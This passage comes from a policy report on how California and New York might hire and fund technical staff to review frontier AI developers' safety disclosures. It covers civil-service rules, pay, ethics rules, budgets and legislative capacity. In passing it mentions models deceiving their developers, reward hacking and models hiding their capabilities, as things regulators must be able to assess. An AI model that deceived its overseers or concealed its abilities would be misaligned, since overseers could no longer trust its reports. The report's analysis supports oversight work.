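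A researcher with a doctorate in physics, no formal coursework in computing, and four years at a nonprofit building model evaluations could plausibly do the technical reading but would not qualify as an IT Specialist II in California. The position requires five years of experience, and the doctorate would not make up for the missing year because it lacks the required 15 units of computing coursework. A colleague with the same nonprofit job and a two-year degree in computing could qualify.

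Even the four years are open to dispute, because an official must decide whether designing tests for AI models counts as "information technology experience". CalHR's *May 2026 Statewide HR Policy Forum* (2026) lists common mistakes in these decisions, including reading only the text of the requirements and judging experience by job title alone. This advice favors the researcher, but each department makes its own decisions and CalHR declines to rule on individual applicants, so one department could accept a candidate whom another rejected.

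The research scientist series might give more credit for the doctorate. In either series, the exam could put the researcher at a disadvantage if its questions cover the classification's usual work. For an IT post, a network administrator might place in the top rank while the researcher came fourth.

Under California's guide, the interview panel should include the hiring manager and someone at the same or a higher classification, but neither has to know anything about model evaluation. An office hiring its first technical reader may therefore have nobody who can tell whether a fluent answer is also a good one. The guide sets no maximum panel size and no single way to judge interviews, so an office could invite a university researcher to join, show each candidate a result like Google's 61% fall in talk of reward hacking, and ask what else the candidate would need to know before believing it.

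Location could deter candidates who get through the hiring process. California has required most staff to work in the office four days a week since July 2026, and more than a third of them work in the Sacramento region. The Office of Emergency Services has its headquarters there, about 90 miles from the labs in San Francisco.

In New York, the researcher would have an easier time with the exam and possibly with the degree requirement, but would struggle to find a job title that requires experience like theirs.

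### Ways round the ordinary process

**Exempt appointments** let an agency choose someone without an exam or an eligible list. California's constitution limits them to certain kinds of positions, such as those the governor appoints, and CalHR approves their pay and publishes it in the *Exempt Salary Schedule* (2026). In New York, an agency has to persuade the Civil Service Commission to place the position in the exempt class.

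California's executive assignment is an intermediate option. It is part of the civil service but has no standard qualifications, so the department can write requirements that suit a machine learning researcher. One 2026 advert, CareerBuilder's *Chief, Financial Planning, Policy & Budgeting Division*, says the post has no classification specification and the appointment is non-tenured. To create a new assignment, a department posts a proposal for 30 days, and the State Personnel Board holds a hearing if anyone objects. The law reserves these posts for people who manage a major function or advise top-level officials. The head of an AI oversight team would fit that description, but a department would struggle to argue that every technical reader fits it too.

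Temporary posts, which California calls limited-term appointments, suit people on leave from a university or anyone who wants to try government for two years. According to CalHR's May slides, the ordinary salary rules do not apply to people without permanent status, which may leave a department more room on pay. But if the temporary post was the person's first state job, the entrance pay rule applies once they become permanent. A researcher earning $140,000 in a temporary post could then drop to $114,084 as a permanent IT Specialist III unless CalHR granted an exception.

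Dropping degree requirements helps people who have experience but a degree in the wrong field. New York has dropped them for 800 job titles, and California has removed college-credit rules for some posts. CalHR's slides also list the definition of a "closely related field" as an area of change. If California made similar changes to its IT job series, a physicist might qualify without going back to school.

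**Above-minimum starting pay** is probably California's most useful tool, because it leaves every protection of the merit system in place. *Government Code section 19836*, as reproduced by Public.Law, lets CalHR authorize a higher starting salary to solve a recruiting problem or to hire a person with extraordinary qualifications. *Hiring Above Minimum Standards for Extraordinary Qualifications* (2010), a memo from the California Department of Personnel Administration, sets standards for individual cases. CalHR's *Section 5* (2026) lists classifications for which a higher rate is routine, including bank and insurance examiners and analysts at the utilities regulator, whose work has something in common with reading a developer's safety documents.

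The routine rates can be modest. In CalHR's example, a newly hired attorney gets $8,588 a month instead of $7,737, an increase of 11%. The same increase would raise an IT Specialist III's starting salary to about $126,600 a year. An individual exception could in principle raise it to the top of the range, $152,880.

### Why the rules exist, and whether they suit this work

The California Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that civil service exams exist to stop officials from hiring friends and relatives regardless of merit. *NY HELPS and the End of the History of Competitive Examinations* (2026), by the New York state workers' union PEF, traces the exams' history. In the 19th century, a new president could replace federal officials with party loyalists. Congress introduced competitive exams in 1883, and New York did the same that year. Since 1894, New York's constitution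 has required appointments by merit and fitness, which the state must test by competitive exam "as far as practicable".

Protection from political pressure matters especially for AI oversight because governors have an interest in good relations with frontier developers. Newsom's office, for example, lists among his achievements a partnership with Anthropic, which supplies AI tools and training to state employees. An official whom the governor's appointees can remove may hesitate to report that such a company's safety case is weak, while a civil servant who has completed probation can report it at less personal risk. Exempt appointees and people in executive assignments, who could easily be a state's most senior technical staff, have much less of this protection.

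The unions also argue that waiving exams is unfair. Henry Garrido of DC37, a union of New York City workers, pointed out that thousands of people have already taken exams and paid the fees, and a waiver lets others go ahead of them. PEF also disagrees with the state about what caused the hiring crisis. It blames late exams, scattered test sites and an understaffed department, and says the state should have fixed the system instead of declaring exams impracticable. PEF accepts that NY HELPS has sped up hiring and brought in a new generation of employees.

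PEF is right that the count of 42,506 hires, which supporters of the program can cite, doesn't measure how good those people are. An elected PEF representative told Garber anonymously that members are angry at newcomers who get promoted ahead of veterans, and that unfilled jobs leave everyone else with more work.

The case for using a standard exam to fill a handful of evaluation posts is weak. An exam is worthwhile when many people compete for the same job and the knowledge tested is stable. Methods for evaluating frontier models change every year, and few officials could write the questions. Published criteria, a competent panel and secure employment would protect against patronage without an exam. NY HELPS shows that a state can waive the exam and still offer a permanent job.

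### Lab shares and the way back to industry

The people with the most relevant experience often own shares in the companies they would oversee. California's Political Reform Act bars officials from taking part in a decision that could foreseeably have a material effect on their finances, and a direct investment of $2,000 or more in a company counts as a financial interest. Most engineers who leave a frontier developer with shares would hold well over that amount. The act also covers advisers if the decision-maker relies on their analysis without substantively reviewing it. A technical employee's superiors will often be unable to do such a review, so the rule would often still apply to the employee when someone else makes the formal decision.

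Under New York's Public Officers Law, state employees should avoid investing in enterprises that their decisions may directly involve. Those with $10,000 or more in an activity that a regulatory agency oversees should also file a public statement.

A former Anthropic researcher who joined one of these offices and kept $500,000 of the company's shares would have to recuse themselves from decisions about Anthropic, the company they understand best. They might also have to recuse themselves from some decisions about OpenAI, because trouble for a close competitor could raise the value of Anthropic's shares. An ethics lawyer would have to determine which ones. There are few large frontier developers, so a team of three or four could lose much of its capacity to one member's recusals.

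The researcher could sell instead. If the shares had cost almost nothing, a single filer in California would owe roughly $140,000 in federal and state tax on the sale, more than a year's starting salary as an IT Specialist III. They would owe tax whenever they sold, so much of what they lose by selling now is the choice of when to pay it and any later rise in the share price. Federal officials who must sell can postpone the tax by reinvesting the money in approved assets, but state employees cannot use that provision. If the company allows sales only at certain times, the researcher might also have to recuse themselves for months before they could sell.

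Past salary causes less trouble because California's ethics rules generally disregard a former employer's payments if the official earned them before taking office and does not expect to return to that employer. Someone on leave from a lab might not meet the last condition.

Neither California nor New York stops a former official from taking a job at a frontier developer. California bars many former officials for one year from representing a new employer before their old agency to influence its decisions, and it permanently bars them from switching sides in a proceeding they took part in. Officials must also stay out of decisions about a company while they negotiate a job with it. New York's bar lasts two years and covers paid work on matters before the old agency, even if the former official has no direct contact with it. These limits would hardly affect an engineer who returned to building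 evaluations. A governance specialist who left New York's AI office might be unable to work on a developer's filings to that office, which could be most of the job.

### What state AI officers report

Most states now have an official in charge of AI, and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed these officials in 2026. They oversee the state's own use of AI, not the companies that develop it. They write rules on which tools employees may use, review agencies' proposals and organize training. Their answers are therefore indirect evidence about staffing for the disclosure laws, but do show how well states have done with an easier task.

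In a survey of 33 states and territories, 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges and 56% had no dedicated AI budget, according to *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The budget figure is stronger evidence because whether a budget exists is a matter of fact, while the staffing figure reflects officials' own opinions, and few managers would call their staff sufficient. In a separate NASCIO survey of chief information officers, who run state technology departments, only 25% had dedicated funding for AI, Smart Cities Dive reported.

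The role is also new. Fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or similar in 2023. Now at least 46 have someone directing AI, and 25 have someone with AI in their title. About three-quarters of the respondents were the first to hold their job in its current form. Nearly all their states had AI policies or guidance, but only 44% of the officers could set statewide policies and standards on their own authority, and just over half could enforce compliance.

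Two appointments in June 2026 show what states hire AI leaders to do. Illinois hired its first chief AI officer, Kader Sakkaria, from the private sector to guide the state's governance, policy and adoption of AI (GovTech, *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector*, 2026). Maryland's new senior adviser will support responsible use of AI in public services and economic development (GovTech, *Maryland’s New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment*, 2026). Neither description mentions judging a developer's safety claims. Someone good at either job may have no experience of model evaluations, so a state with a well-run AI office cannot assume that the office has someone who can review those claims for other agencies.

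The posts may not be secure either. Chief information officers created most of them by directive, without a law or an executive order, and a successor could presumably reverse the directive. NASCIO's *State CIOs Navigate Through Uncertainty* (2025) put the median tenure of a state chief information officer at just over two years.

### Vacancies and turnover

The table shows average vacancy rates by department in California for July 2024 to June 2025, from the California Department of Finance's *Position Vacancy Report* (2026). The first three departments have duties under SB 53. The privacy agency does not, but it is a useful precedent because it is a small, young regulator of technology companies.

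| Department | Authorized positions | Average vacancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | 1,912 | 23.1% |
| Department of Justice | 6,078 | 17.3% |
| Department of Technology | 1,105 | 14.5% |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | 52 | 29.5% |
| State Personnel Board | 75 | 24.8% |

Of the three departments with SB 53 duties, the one that receives developers' confidential reports has the highest vacancy rate, and that rate barely changed during the year. About 15 of the privacy agency's 52 positions were vacant. At the State Personnel Board, which helps run the hiring system, the vacancy rate rose from 20% to 34% over the same 12 months. The statewide rate has since fallen, from 17.1% in 2025 to 15.7% in August 2026, according to Abridged.

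A department can lower its vacancy rate by eliminating positions, without hiring more people. In SEIU Local 1000's *2025 Recruitment and Retention Committee Report* (2026), produced by a joint state-union committee, the vacancy rate for tax auditors fell from 38% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025. The number of auditors at work rose only from 316 to 319, and the rate fell because authorized positions dropped from 498 to 390. California has eliminated vacant positions on a large scale. The Joint Legislative Budget Committee recorded a proposal in May 2025 to eliminate 6,002 of them and save $490 million. Departments may also leave posts empty to save money, so a high rate does not prove that nobody suitable applied.

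The joint committee also looked at the IT Specialist I, a general technical classification, and concluded that the data did not support the union's claim of a recruitment and retention problem. California can apparently fill ordinary IT jobs at its usual salaries. Evaluation researchers have no classification of their own, so a shortage of them would not show up in these figures.

New York's state agencies made 18,551 new hires in 2024 and lost 15,132 people, according to a state comptroller's report reprinted in Yonkers Times' *Despite Third Straight Year of State Workforce Expansion, OT Costs Increased*. The losses amounted to about a tenth of the workforce, and most were not retirements. At that rate, an AI office with five technical staff would have to replace one every two years. Engineers with offers from labs would probably leave more often.

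For an office with only one biologist, data on how long particular posts stay open would be more useful than a vacancy rate. Minnesota's legislature has required an official count, and Minnesota Management and Budget's *State Agency Open Positions Report* (2026) lists openings that agencies have advertised for at least 180 days, along with the job classes that take longest to fill. If the biologist's post stayed open that long, nobody in the office could judge the claims about pathogens in at least two rounds of quarterly summaries.

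## What California and New York have budgeted for, and whom they have hired

California Governor Newsom proposed ten posts for SB 53 in the 2026–27 budget, two in the office that receives developers' confidential reports and eight in the department that can sue developers. New York's legislature gave the state's new AI office $10.4 million, about half of what Governor Hochul had requested. The office's first full-time hire is a lawyer, as is the head of the state Attorney General's new AI unit.

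### California's first estimate

In August 2025, a month before it became law, SB 53 assigned most of the work of reading reports to the Attorney General, who runs the Department of Justice. Under that version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Attorney General would have set up the channel for incident reports, reviewed every report from a large developer and published a yearly summary. From 2030, large developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, who would have sent the Attorney General a summary of the findings.

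The department wanted eight staff for this work, a mix of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section. It expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including outside consultants. It told the committee it could not absorb the cost. The first-year figure is probably lower because the law would take effect halfway through the state's fiscal year, which begins in July.

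Dividing the $2 million among eight posts gives $250,000 each. That is 2.2 times the starting salary of an IT Specialist III, but it has to cover pensions, health insurance, office costs and the consultants as well as salary. If the consultants took $400,000, $200,000 per post would remain, and if they took $800,000, $150,000 would. An Attorney III at the top of the pay range costs about $211,000, including a pension worth 15% of salary, so $250,000 per post is roughly what a team of well-paid state lawyers would need.

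The average doesn't show how the department meant to divide the money. Legal secretaries cost much less than attorneys, which might have left enough for one expensive expert. But an IT Specialist III can earn at most $152,880 regardless of the budget, and the department may have wanted the IT specialists to build and run the reporting system rather than assess the reports. Only the consultant budget clearly allowed the department to pay market rates for technical review. At an assumed $400 an hour, $400,000 would buy 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's time, for all large developers combined.

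### The reports moved and the posts stayed

Amendments to SB 53 on September 5, 2025 moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers before their vote, lists the other changes in that round, some of which reduced the need for technical staff. The Attorney General lost the power to update the legal definitions by regulation, and the Department of Technology got the lighter task of recommending changes to the legislature. Several kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they had caused actual harm.

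But the amendments also took away outside help that the state could have had for free. They dropped the yearly audits, which would have given officials an outside expert's findings. The August version would also have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use, and researchers at METR or a university could have pointed out the weak ones. The amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, which may never get a technical reading unless the Office of Emergency Services hires or consults someone who can do one.

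The September analysis estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year to receive the summaries, review incident reports and write its yearly report, plus a one-time sum to set up the system. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year. The estimate for the Department of Justice fell to at least the low hundreds of thousands, and applied only if the department hired enforcement staff. A second California Legislature analysis of the amended bill still included the August estimate of eight posts, so lawmakers had two incompatible accounts of who would do the work.

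The governor's 2026–27 proposals appear in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), from a hearing in March.

| Office | August 2025 estimate | September 2025 estimate | Governor's 2026–27 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 posts; $2 million a year | Low hundreds of thousands at a minimum, if it hires for enforcement | 8 posts; $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
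| Office of Emergency Services | No role | Possibly low millions a year, plus set-up costs | 2 posts; $618,000 a year |

Committee staff recommended holding both items open, which means putting off a decision, so the final budget may differ from these figures.

The Department of Justice no longer had to handle incident reports, but it still asked for eight people, the same number as before. It may have wanted them all for investigations and lawsuits, since it still has to enforce the act and report each year on what whistleblowers disclose. It may also have reused its earlier plan. Committee staff found the request roughly consistent with the estimates made while the bill was before the legislature, but it matches only the August estimate, not the September one.

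Staff noted that the Office of Emergency Services' $618,000 request for SB 53 had no earlier estimate to match. According to the governor's administration, late amendments had kept the office's costs out of the analysis. However, the September floor analysis did include an estimate, and the request is well below it. The agenda says the money is for a way to report incidents and a way to submit the confidential summaries, but it does not mention anyone to assess the reports or summaries.

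### Ten posts in proportion

The same agenda contains the governor's requests for several other new laws, which makes it possible to see whether SB 53 received unusual treatment.

| New law | Office | Posts | Money in 2026–27 | Money per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier AI | Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| AB 478, pets in evacuations | Emergency Services | 3 | $668,000 | $223,000 |
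| AB 979, AI cybersecurity playbook | Emergency Services | 2 | $717,000 | $359,000 |
| SB 53, frontier AI | Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 |
| AB 853, AI Transparency Act | Justice | 4 | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| SB 41, pharmacy benefit managers | Justice | 3 | $883,000 | $294,000 |
| AB 56, social media warning labels | Justice | 2 | $595,000 | $298,000 |

California's Office of Emergency Services would get two people to handle reports on catastrophic AI risk and three to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. A smaller AI team is defensible because only a few companies are large frontier developers, while the pet work involves every local government in the state. But losing one person would halve the AI team, and the office's vacancy rate averaged 23% in 2024–25.

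SB 53 would cost the Department of Justice slightly less per post than enforcing rules on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage prescription drug coverage. If the department had planned to pay extra for scarce machine learning skills, SB 53 would probably have cost more per post than its other new laws. The comparison is imperfect because legal secretaries or junior analysts could lower the average, but the figures look like those for an ordinary consumer-protection team.

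The proposed $618,000 may be enough for the Office of Emergency Services to hire two technical readers at Google DeepMind salaries. At $213,500 each, the midpoint of the company's range for risk assessment, they would cost about $491,000 a year, including pension contributions of 15%. That would leave $127,000 for health insurance, software and everything else, which is tight but possible. The obstacle is the state pay scale, because salaries in the IT specialist series do not go that high.

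The subcommittee listed both SB 53 requests among the items that officials would not present. Tina Curry, the acting director of the Office of Emergency Services, opened with a long statement about wildfire recovery, delayed federal disaster money and emergency calls, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026). She referred to SB 53 only indirectly, as one of three changes to carry out new laws that she did not name. That is a fair use of a hearing on a $3 billion budget, but nobody can ask who will read the submissions if the item is never discussed.

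The office's record with a much larger technical project is discouraging. It expected to finish a digital system for 911 calls by 2022, at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, criticized it for changing plans without explaining the alternatives and their costs. A confidential channel for a few companies is far simpler to build, but it has to be secure. Business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 warned that cybercriminals and foreign adversaries would try to obtain the summaries. Protecting the summaries is another technical job for the same small team.

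The office also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the state's threat assessment system, whose staff could plausibly help with a report of stolen model weights. They would be less well prepared to decide whether a model had deceived its developer.

### What California expected private auditing to cost

California lawmakers have also considered having private auditors do some of the technical work. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enroll with the state's Government Operations Agency and let the public report misconduct by auditors. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate covered building and maintaining an online platform, employing program and IT staff, managing data, handling complaints, and running the fund that would hold the auditors'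 fees.

That is 1.8 to 3.5 times what the governor later proposed for SB 53 across both departments, and it would fund much simpler work. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, auditors had to submit their contact details, any accreditations, a description of their services in at most 200 words, and a standard operating procedure with evidence for any claims about its reliability. The agency had to publish this information but did not have to test whether an auditor was competent, so most of its work would be checking that submissions met the formal requirements.

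The difference may be partly due to volume, since AB 1405 covered auditors of many kinds of AI system and SB 53 concerns only frontier developers. But early estimates are also rough. An agency that doubts it can do a job has reason to ask for a lot of money, and one that expects to fit the job around existing work may ask for too little. The gap between $618,000 for a secure channel and at least $5 million for a public register is too wide for both figures to be reliable guides to the cost of this kind of system.

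Opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that AI auditing lacked both accepted standards and qualified people. If qualified people are scarce, a register would not relieve the shortage, and a state trying to hire its own readers would face it too.

The cost estimates for SB 813, under which the state would designate private bodies to assess AI models, are even vaguer. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (January 2026) cites an "unknown, potentially significant" cost to the Department of Justice for designating those bodies. By then, however, the bill gave that job to a new commission under the Government Operations Agency, so the estimate seems to be left over from an earlier version. It includes no figure for the commission, which would have to judge whether each applicant's plan dealt adequately with risk. It is more specific about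 the courts, where a day costs about $10,500 in staff time and a long dispute could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### New York's office and who pays for it

The RAISE Act created an office in the Department of Financial Services but did not name it. In January 2026, Governor Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the same department to oversee the state's AI rules (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). DIGIT is the office the act created. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, identifies it as the office that will receive developers' incident reports and quarterly assessments.

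DIGIT's job extends beyond the RAISE Act. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the Department of Financial Services, presented it to legislators as a central authority on digital safety and the governance of technology, and mentioned it in connection with protecting New Yorkers online (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). She called DIGIT a stand-alone office that her department would support, though its budget is part of the department's. An expert whom DIGIT hires could spend much of the week on matters unrelated to frontier models.

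Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT. The legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), which gives no reason for the cut. Lawmakers may have expected DIGIT to do less, since they also rejected new rules on data brokers proposed in the same part of the budget. The reduced budget is still about 3.7 times what California's governor proposed for SB 53 across both departments.

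The budget report does not give the number of posts, but other budget figures allow a rough estimate. The same budget includes $1.7 million for ten new enforcement staff at the Office of Cannabis Management, or $170,000 each. At that rate, DIGIT's $10.4 million would pay for about 61 people. It would pay for about 38 at the $275,000 per post that California's Department of Justice requested. DIGIT will probably employ fewer people than either estimate, since it also needs computer systems and a secure channel for confidential submissions, and only some of its staff will work on the RAISE Act. It could still afford several technical readers. Raising the pay of a team of five from the grade 27 hiring rate to Google DeepMind's midpoint salary would take about $509,000 a year in total, or 5% of the money.

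Each large frontier developer pays a pro rata share of the cost of administering the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A developer that fails to pay, or to file its disclosure statement, can owe $1,000 for each day of delay, plus its unpaid share and the state's legal costs. If the state split all of DIGIT's $10.4 million equally among five large developers, each would owe about $2.1 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The real charge should be smaller because the act covers only part of DIGIT's work.

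California pays for its SB 53 posts from the General Fund, its main pool of tax revenue, where they compete for money with schools, prisons and other programs. Its Department of Justice can pay for some of its work from a fund of penalties from consumer-protection cases, and the governor proposed using that fund for the four AI Transparency Act posts. But the state has borrowed $280 million from the penalty fund in two years, and the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee expected its balance to drop to $1.9 million in 2026–27. A charge on developers is a steadier source of money than the General Fund or the penalty fund.

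Even with the charge, the legislature still decides how much DIGIT may spend. A handful of rich companies pay for every person who examines them, so they have a reason to dispute the bill if the office grows. But the fee would be tiny compared with their revenue, and a developer that fought it would draw attention to what the office was about to read.

The department has built technical teams before. Asrow told legislators that under her leadership it had tripled the staff who regulate virtual currency companies, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She also said the department's insurance fraud bureau had grown by 28% in six months. She was describing her own record while asking for money, and she did not say how large the virtual currency team was at the start. Still, her account suggests that the department can recruit quickly when it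 has the funds.

The department has a different kind of experience with AI. Its 2024 guidance covered the use of AI in insurance pricing, customer complaints and cybersecurity, with a focus on financial companies that buy or use AI. Someone who can tell whether an insurer's pricing model discriminates would understand much of the statistics in a safety report, but may never have tested whether a language model was hiding its capabilities.

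### The first appointments

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director responsible for implementing the RAISE Act. Gilman previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, a California company that sells AI security products. Spangler, citing the company's biography page, adds that Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham's law school.

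A compliance lawyer is a reasonable choice for the first few months. DIGIT's earliest tasks were to register developers and prepare for incident reports, and it may have to write rules. Someone who has run a compliance department knows how companies organize their filings and where they are likely to cut corners. Gilman joined 102 days before the act was due to take effect, so hiring someone who could set up the process was more urgent than hiring someone who could criticize an evaluation.

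The next few months will be harder for an office without technical staff. If large developers keep to the default schedule, their first quarterly summaries could arrive by the end of March 2027. Hiring in California takes about 90 days when it goes well. At that pace, a New York office would need to start looking before the end of 2026 to have an evaluation researcher in time for those summaries. Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" that could shut down an AI system. To judge whether one would work, DIGIT would need people who understand how developers run their models.

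Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team on November 17, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). ASSET must also enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and the distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It will propose policy and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office.

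That last duty implies ASSET intends to employ some technical staff. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the unit was already hiring. Given the rest of its caseload, a forensic analyst who can recover chat logs may be more useful to the unit than an evaluation researcher, and with a small budget it might not hire both.

The table compares the known posts and teams with the four levels of work. The entries for the California teams are based on the governor's proposals and, for the Department of Justice, the job types in the August 2025 plan.

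| Post or team | Background or duties | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services, two posts | Incident reports and confidential summaries | Formal check |
| California Department of Justice, eight posts | Attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with consultants | Formal check and legal review; technical reading only if the consultants do it |
| DIGIT, deputy director | Technology lawyer, former head of compliance | Formal check and legal review |
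| ASSET, head | Lawyer from the Economic Justice Division | Legal review |
| ASSET, other staff | Enforcement, policy and technical support for investigations | Legal review; technical reading if it hires for it |

None of these posts clearly involves technical reading, and none involves independent testing. The job titles are better evidence of what the offices planned to do than of what their staff can do, since an IT specialist might have spent years building model evaluations, and a lawyer can learn to ask an expert the right questions.

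Another reason for the number of lawyers is that both acts depend on the Attorney General to bring cases against companies that can afford excellent lawyers. The states may also have to defend the acts if the federal government challenges them. A single lawsuit over whether New York may regulate frontier developers at all could occupy several attorneys for years.

New York's division of labor makes DIGIT's first technical hire especially important. DIGIT may pass developers' reports and summaries on to the Attorney General. If nobody at DIGIT can evaluate their technical content, the cases most likely to reach ASSET are those in which a developer filed late or not at all. DIGIT would probably not pass on a summary that arrived on time but described a weak test as a strong one.

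Lawyers also disagree, or at least write unclearly, about how far New York can punish misleading claims about risk. The act forbids such claims, but Davis Polk notes that it provides no way to enforce this against frontier developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The state can act only against large developers, it says, and only for false statements about following their own frameworks. EconoTimes, however, includes statements about catastrophic risk among those the law covers. If Davis Polk is right, ASSET would have less use for someone who can tell whether a claim about a model's dangers is misleading, because it could not go to court over many such claims. DIGIT would still need that person to advise the legislature.

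### What the offices have done so far

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, seven weeks after Gilman's appointment. The rest of the act takes effect on January 1, which is also the deadline for large developers to register, so New York cannot yet have an enforcement record. DIGIT must also report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act, which will be difficult to do well from registration counts alone. The Attorney General's office has publicized a portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers, so workers who use the portal have to rely on other laws for protection.

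California has had more time than New York. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the governor proposed funding for the fiscal year that began in July. In between, large developers on the default schedule would have owed two rounds of quarterly summaries. The Office of Emergency Services may have temporarily assigned existing staff to receive them alongside their other work. The office's yearly incident reports will give little indication of whether it can interpret what it receives, because the reports must be anonymized and the summaries are confidential.

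The public can also complain, but where to do so depends on the complaint. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services or to DIGIT, though Davis Polk notes that New York's department can choose whether to review public reports. A developer can break its own safety framework without harming anyone, so a complaint about such a breach is usually not an incident report. Only the Attorney General can take such a case to court. The RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits, and only the state can seek civil penalties under SB 53.

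Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own. An outside group complains that a new model has this ability and was released without the safeguards. The developer replies that the model never crossed the threshold because it succeeded only against a simplified practice network. One of the eight people at California's Department of Justice could establish what the framework promised and when the model came out. The department would need someone who had built a practice network to decide whether this one was a fair test, and under its budget request that work would go to the consultants.

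## State legislatures: short sessions and few staff

State legislators decide what an AI office must do and how much it can spend, and they rely on their own staff to work out the details. A bill drafter chooses the words that determine whether a model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident. A fiscal analyst compares an agency's request with earlier estimates, as California's committee staff did with the positions for SB 53. Committee staff also suggest hearing questions that a legislator may not think to ask, such as who at the Office of Emergency Services will read developers' summaries.

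These staff have many AI bills to read. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 laws, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (2026). Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that the latest sessions have been even busier.

### Full-time, hybrid and part-time legislatures

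The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) groups legislatures by members' working time, pay and number of staff. The categories and working times below come from NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), which takes the working times from a 2014 survey. Salaries and staff numbers come from State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*, which averages NCSL data from about 2021.

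| Category | States | Share of a full-time job | Average salary | Average staff | Staff per legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 10 | 84% | $76,253 | 1,198 | 7.9 |
| Hybrid | 26 | 74% | $29,978 | 622 | 4.6 |
| Part-time | 14 | 57% | $11,553 | 230 | 1.7 |

Even these figures overstate the capacity to examine a bill, because the working time includes campaigning and helping constituents, and the staff counts include clerks, security officers and press secretaries.

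Williams's *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures* reports that the average session lasts 120 days and that 11 states set no limit. Utah's constitution limits the regular session to 45 days. A Utah committee that wanted an outside expert to check a definition would have about six weeks to find one, get an answer and amend the bill, while handling the rest of its agenda.

NCSL's latest staff census, from 2021, counted more than 33,000 legislative staff in the states and territories. New York, California and Pennsylvania employ nearly a quarter of them. The total has declined since 1996. The share who work only during the session has fallen from 37% in 1979 to 15%, so a larger share of staff have a chance to build up knowledge between sessions.

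### How four legislatures compare

Political scientists call a legislature professional if its members have enough time, pay and staff to make policy independently. Kousser explains in *Importance of State Legislatures Then and Now* (2025) that reformers in the last century wanted legislatures that could change proposals and design their own bills with the help of expert staff.

The usual measure is an index by the political scientist Peverill Squire, who describes the latest version in *A Squire Index Update* (2023). It divides a legislature's member pay, days in session and staff per member by the figures for Congress, then averages the three ratios, so a score of 1 means equality with Congress. The median state scored 0.235 in 2021.

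The table compares California and New York with two legislatures that have far fewer resources. Utah's is part-time and Virginia's is a hybrid. Virginia's members ordered a study of private AI assessors in 2026. NCSL publishes staff numbers only in bands, so the table gives staff per member as a range.

| State | Staff, 2021 | Members | Staff per member | Squire score (rank) | Score on pay and staff only | Days in session, relative to Congress |
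|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2,000–3,000 | 120 | 17–25 | 0.732 (1st) | 0.681 | 0.83 |
| New York | 2,000–3,000 | 213 | 9–14 | 0.699 (3rd) | 0.526 | 1.05 |
| Virginia | 500–999 | 140 | 4–7 | 0.149 (38th) | 0.118 | 0.21 |
| Utah | 100–299 | 104 | 1–3 | 0.101 (46th) | 0.061 | 0.18 |

The last column is three times the full score minus twice the score on pay and staff. For Virginia, this is 3 × 0.149 − 2 × 0.118 = 0.211.

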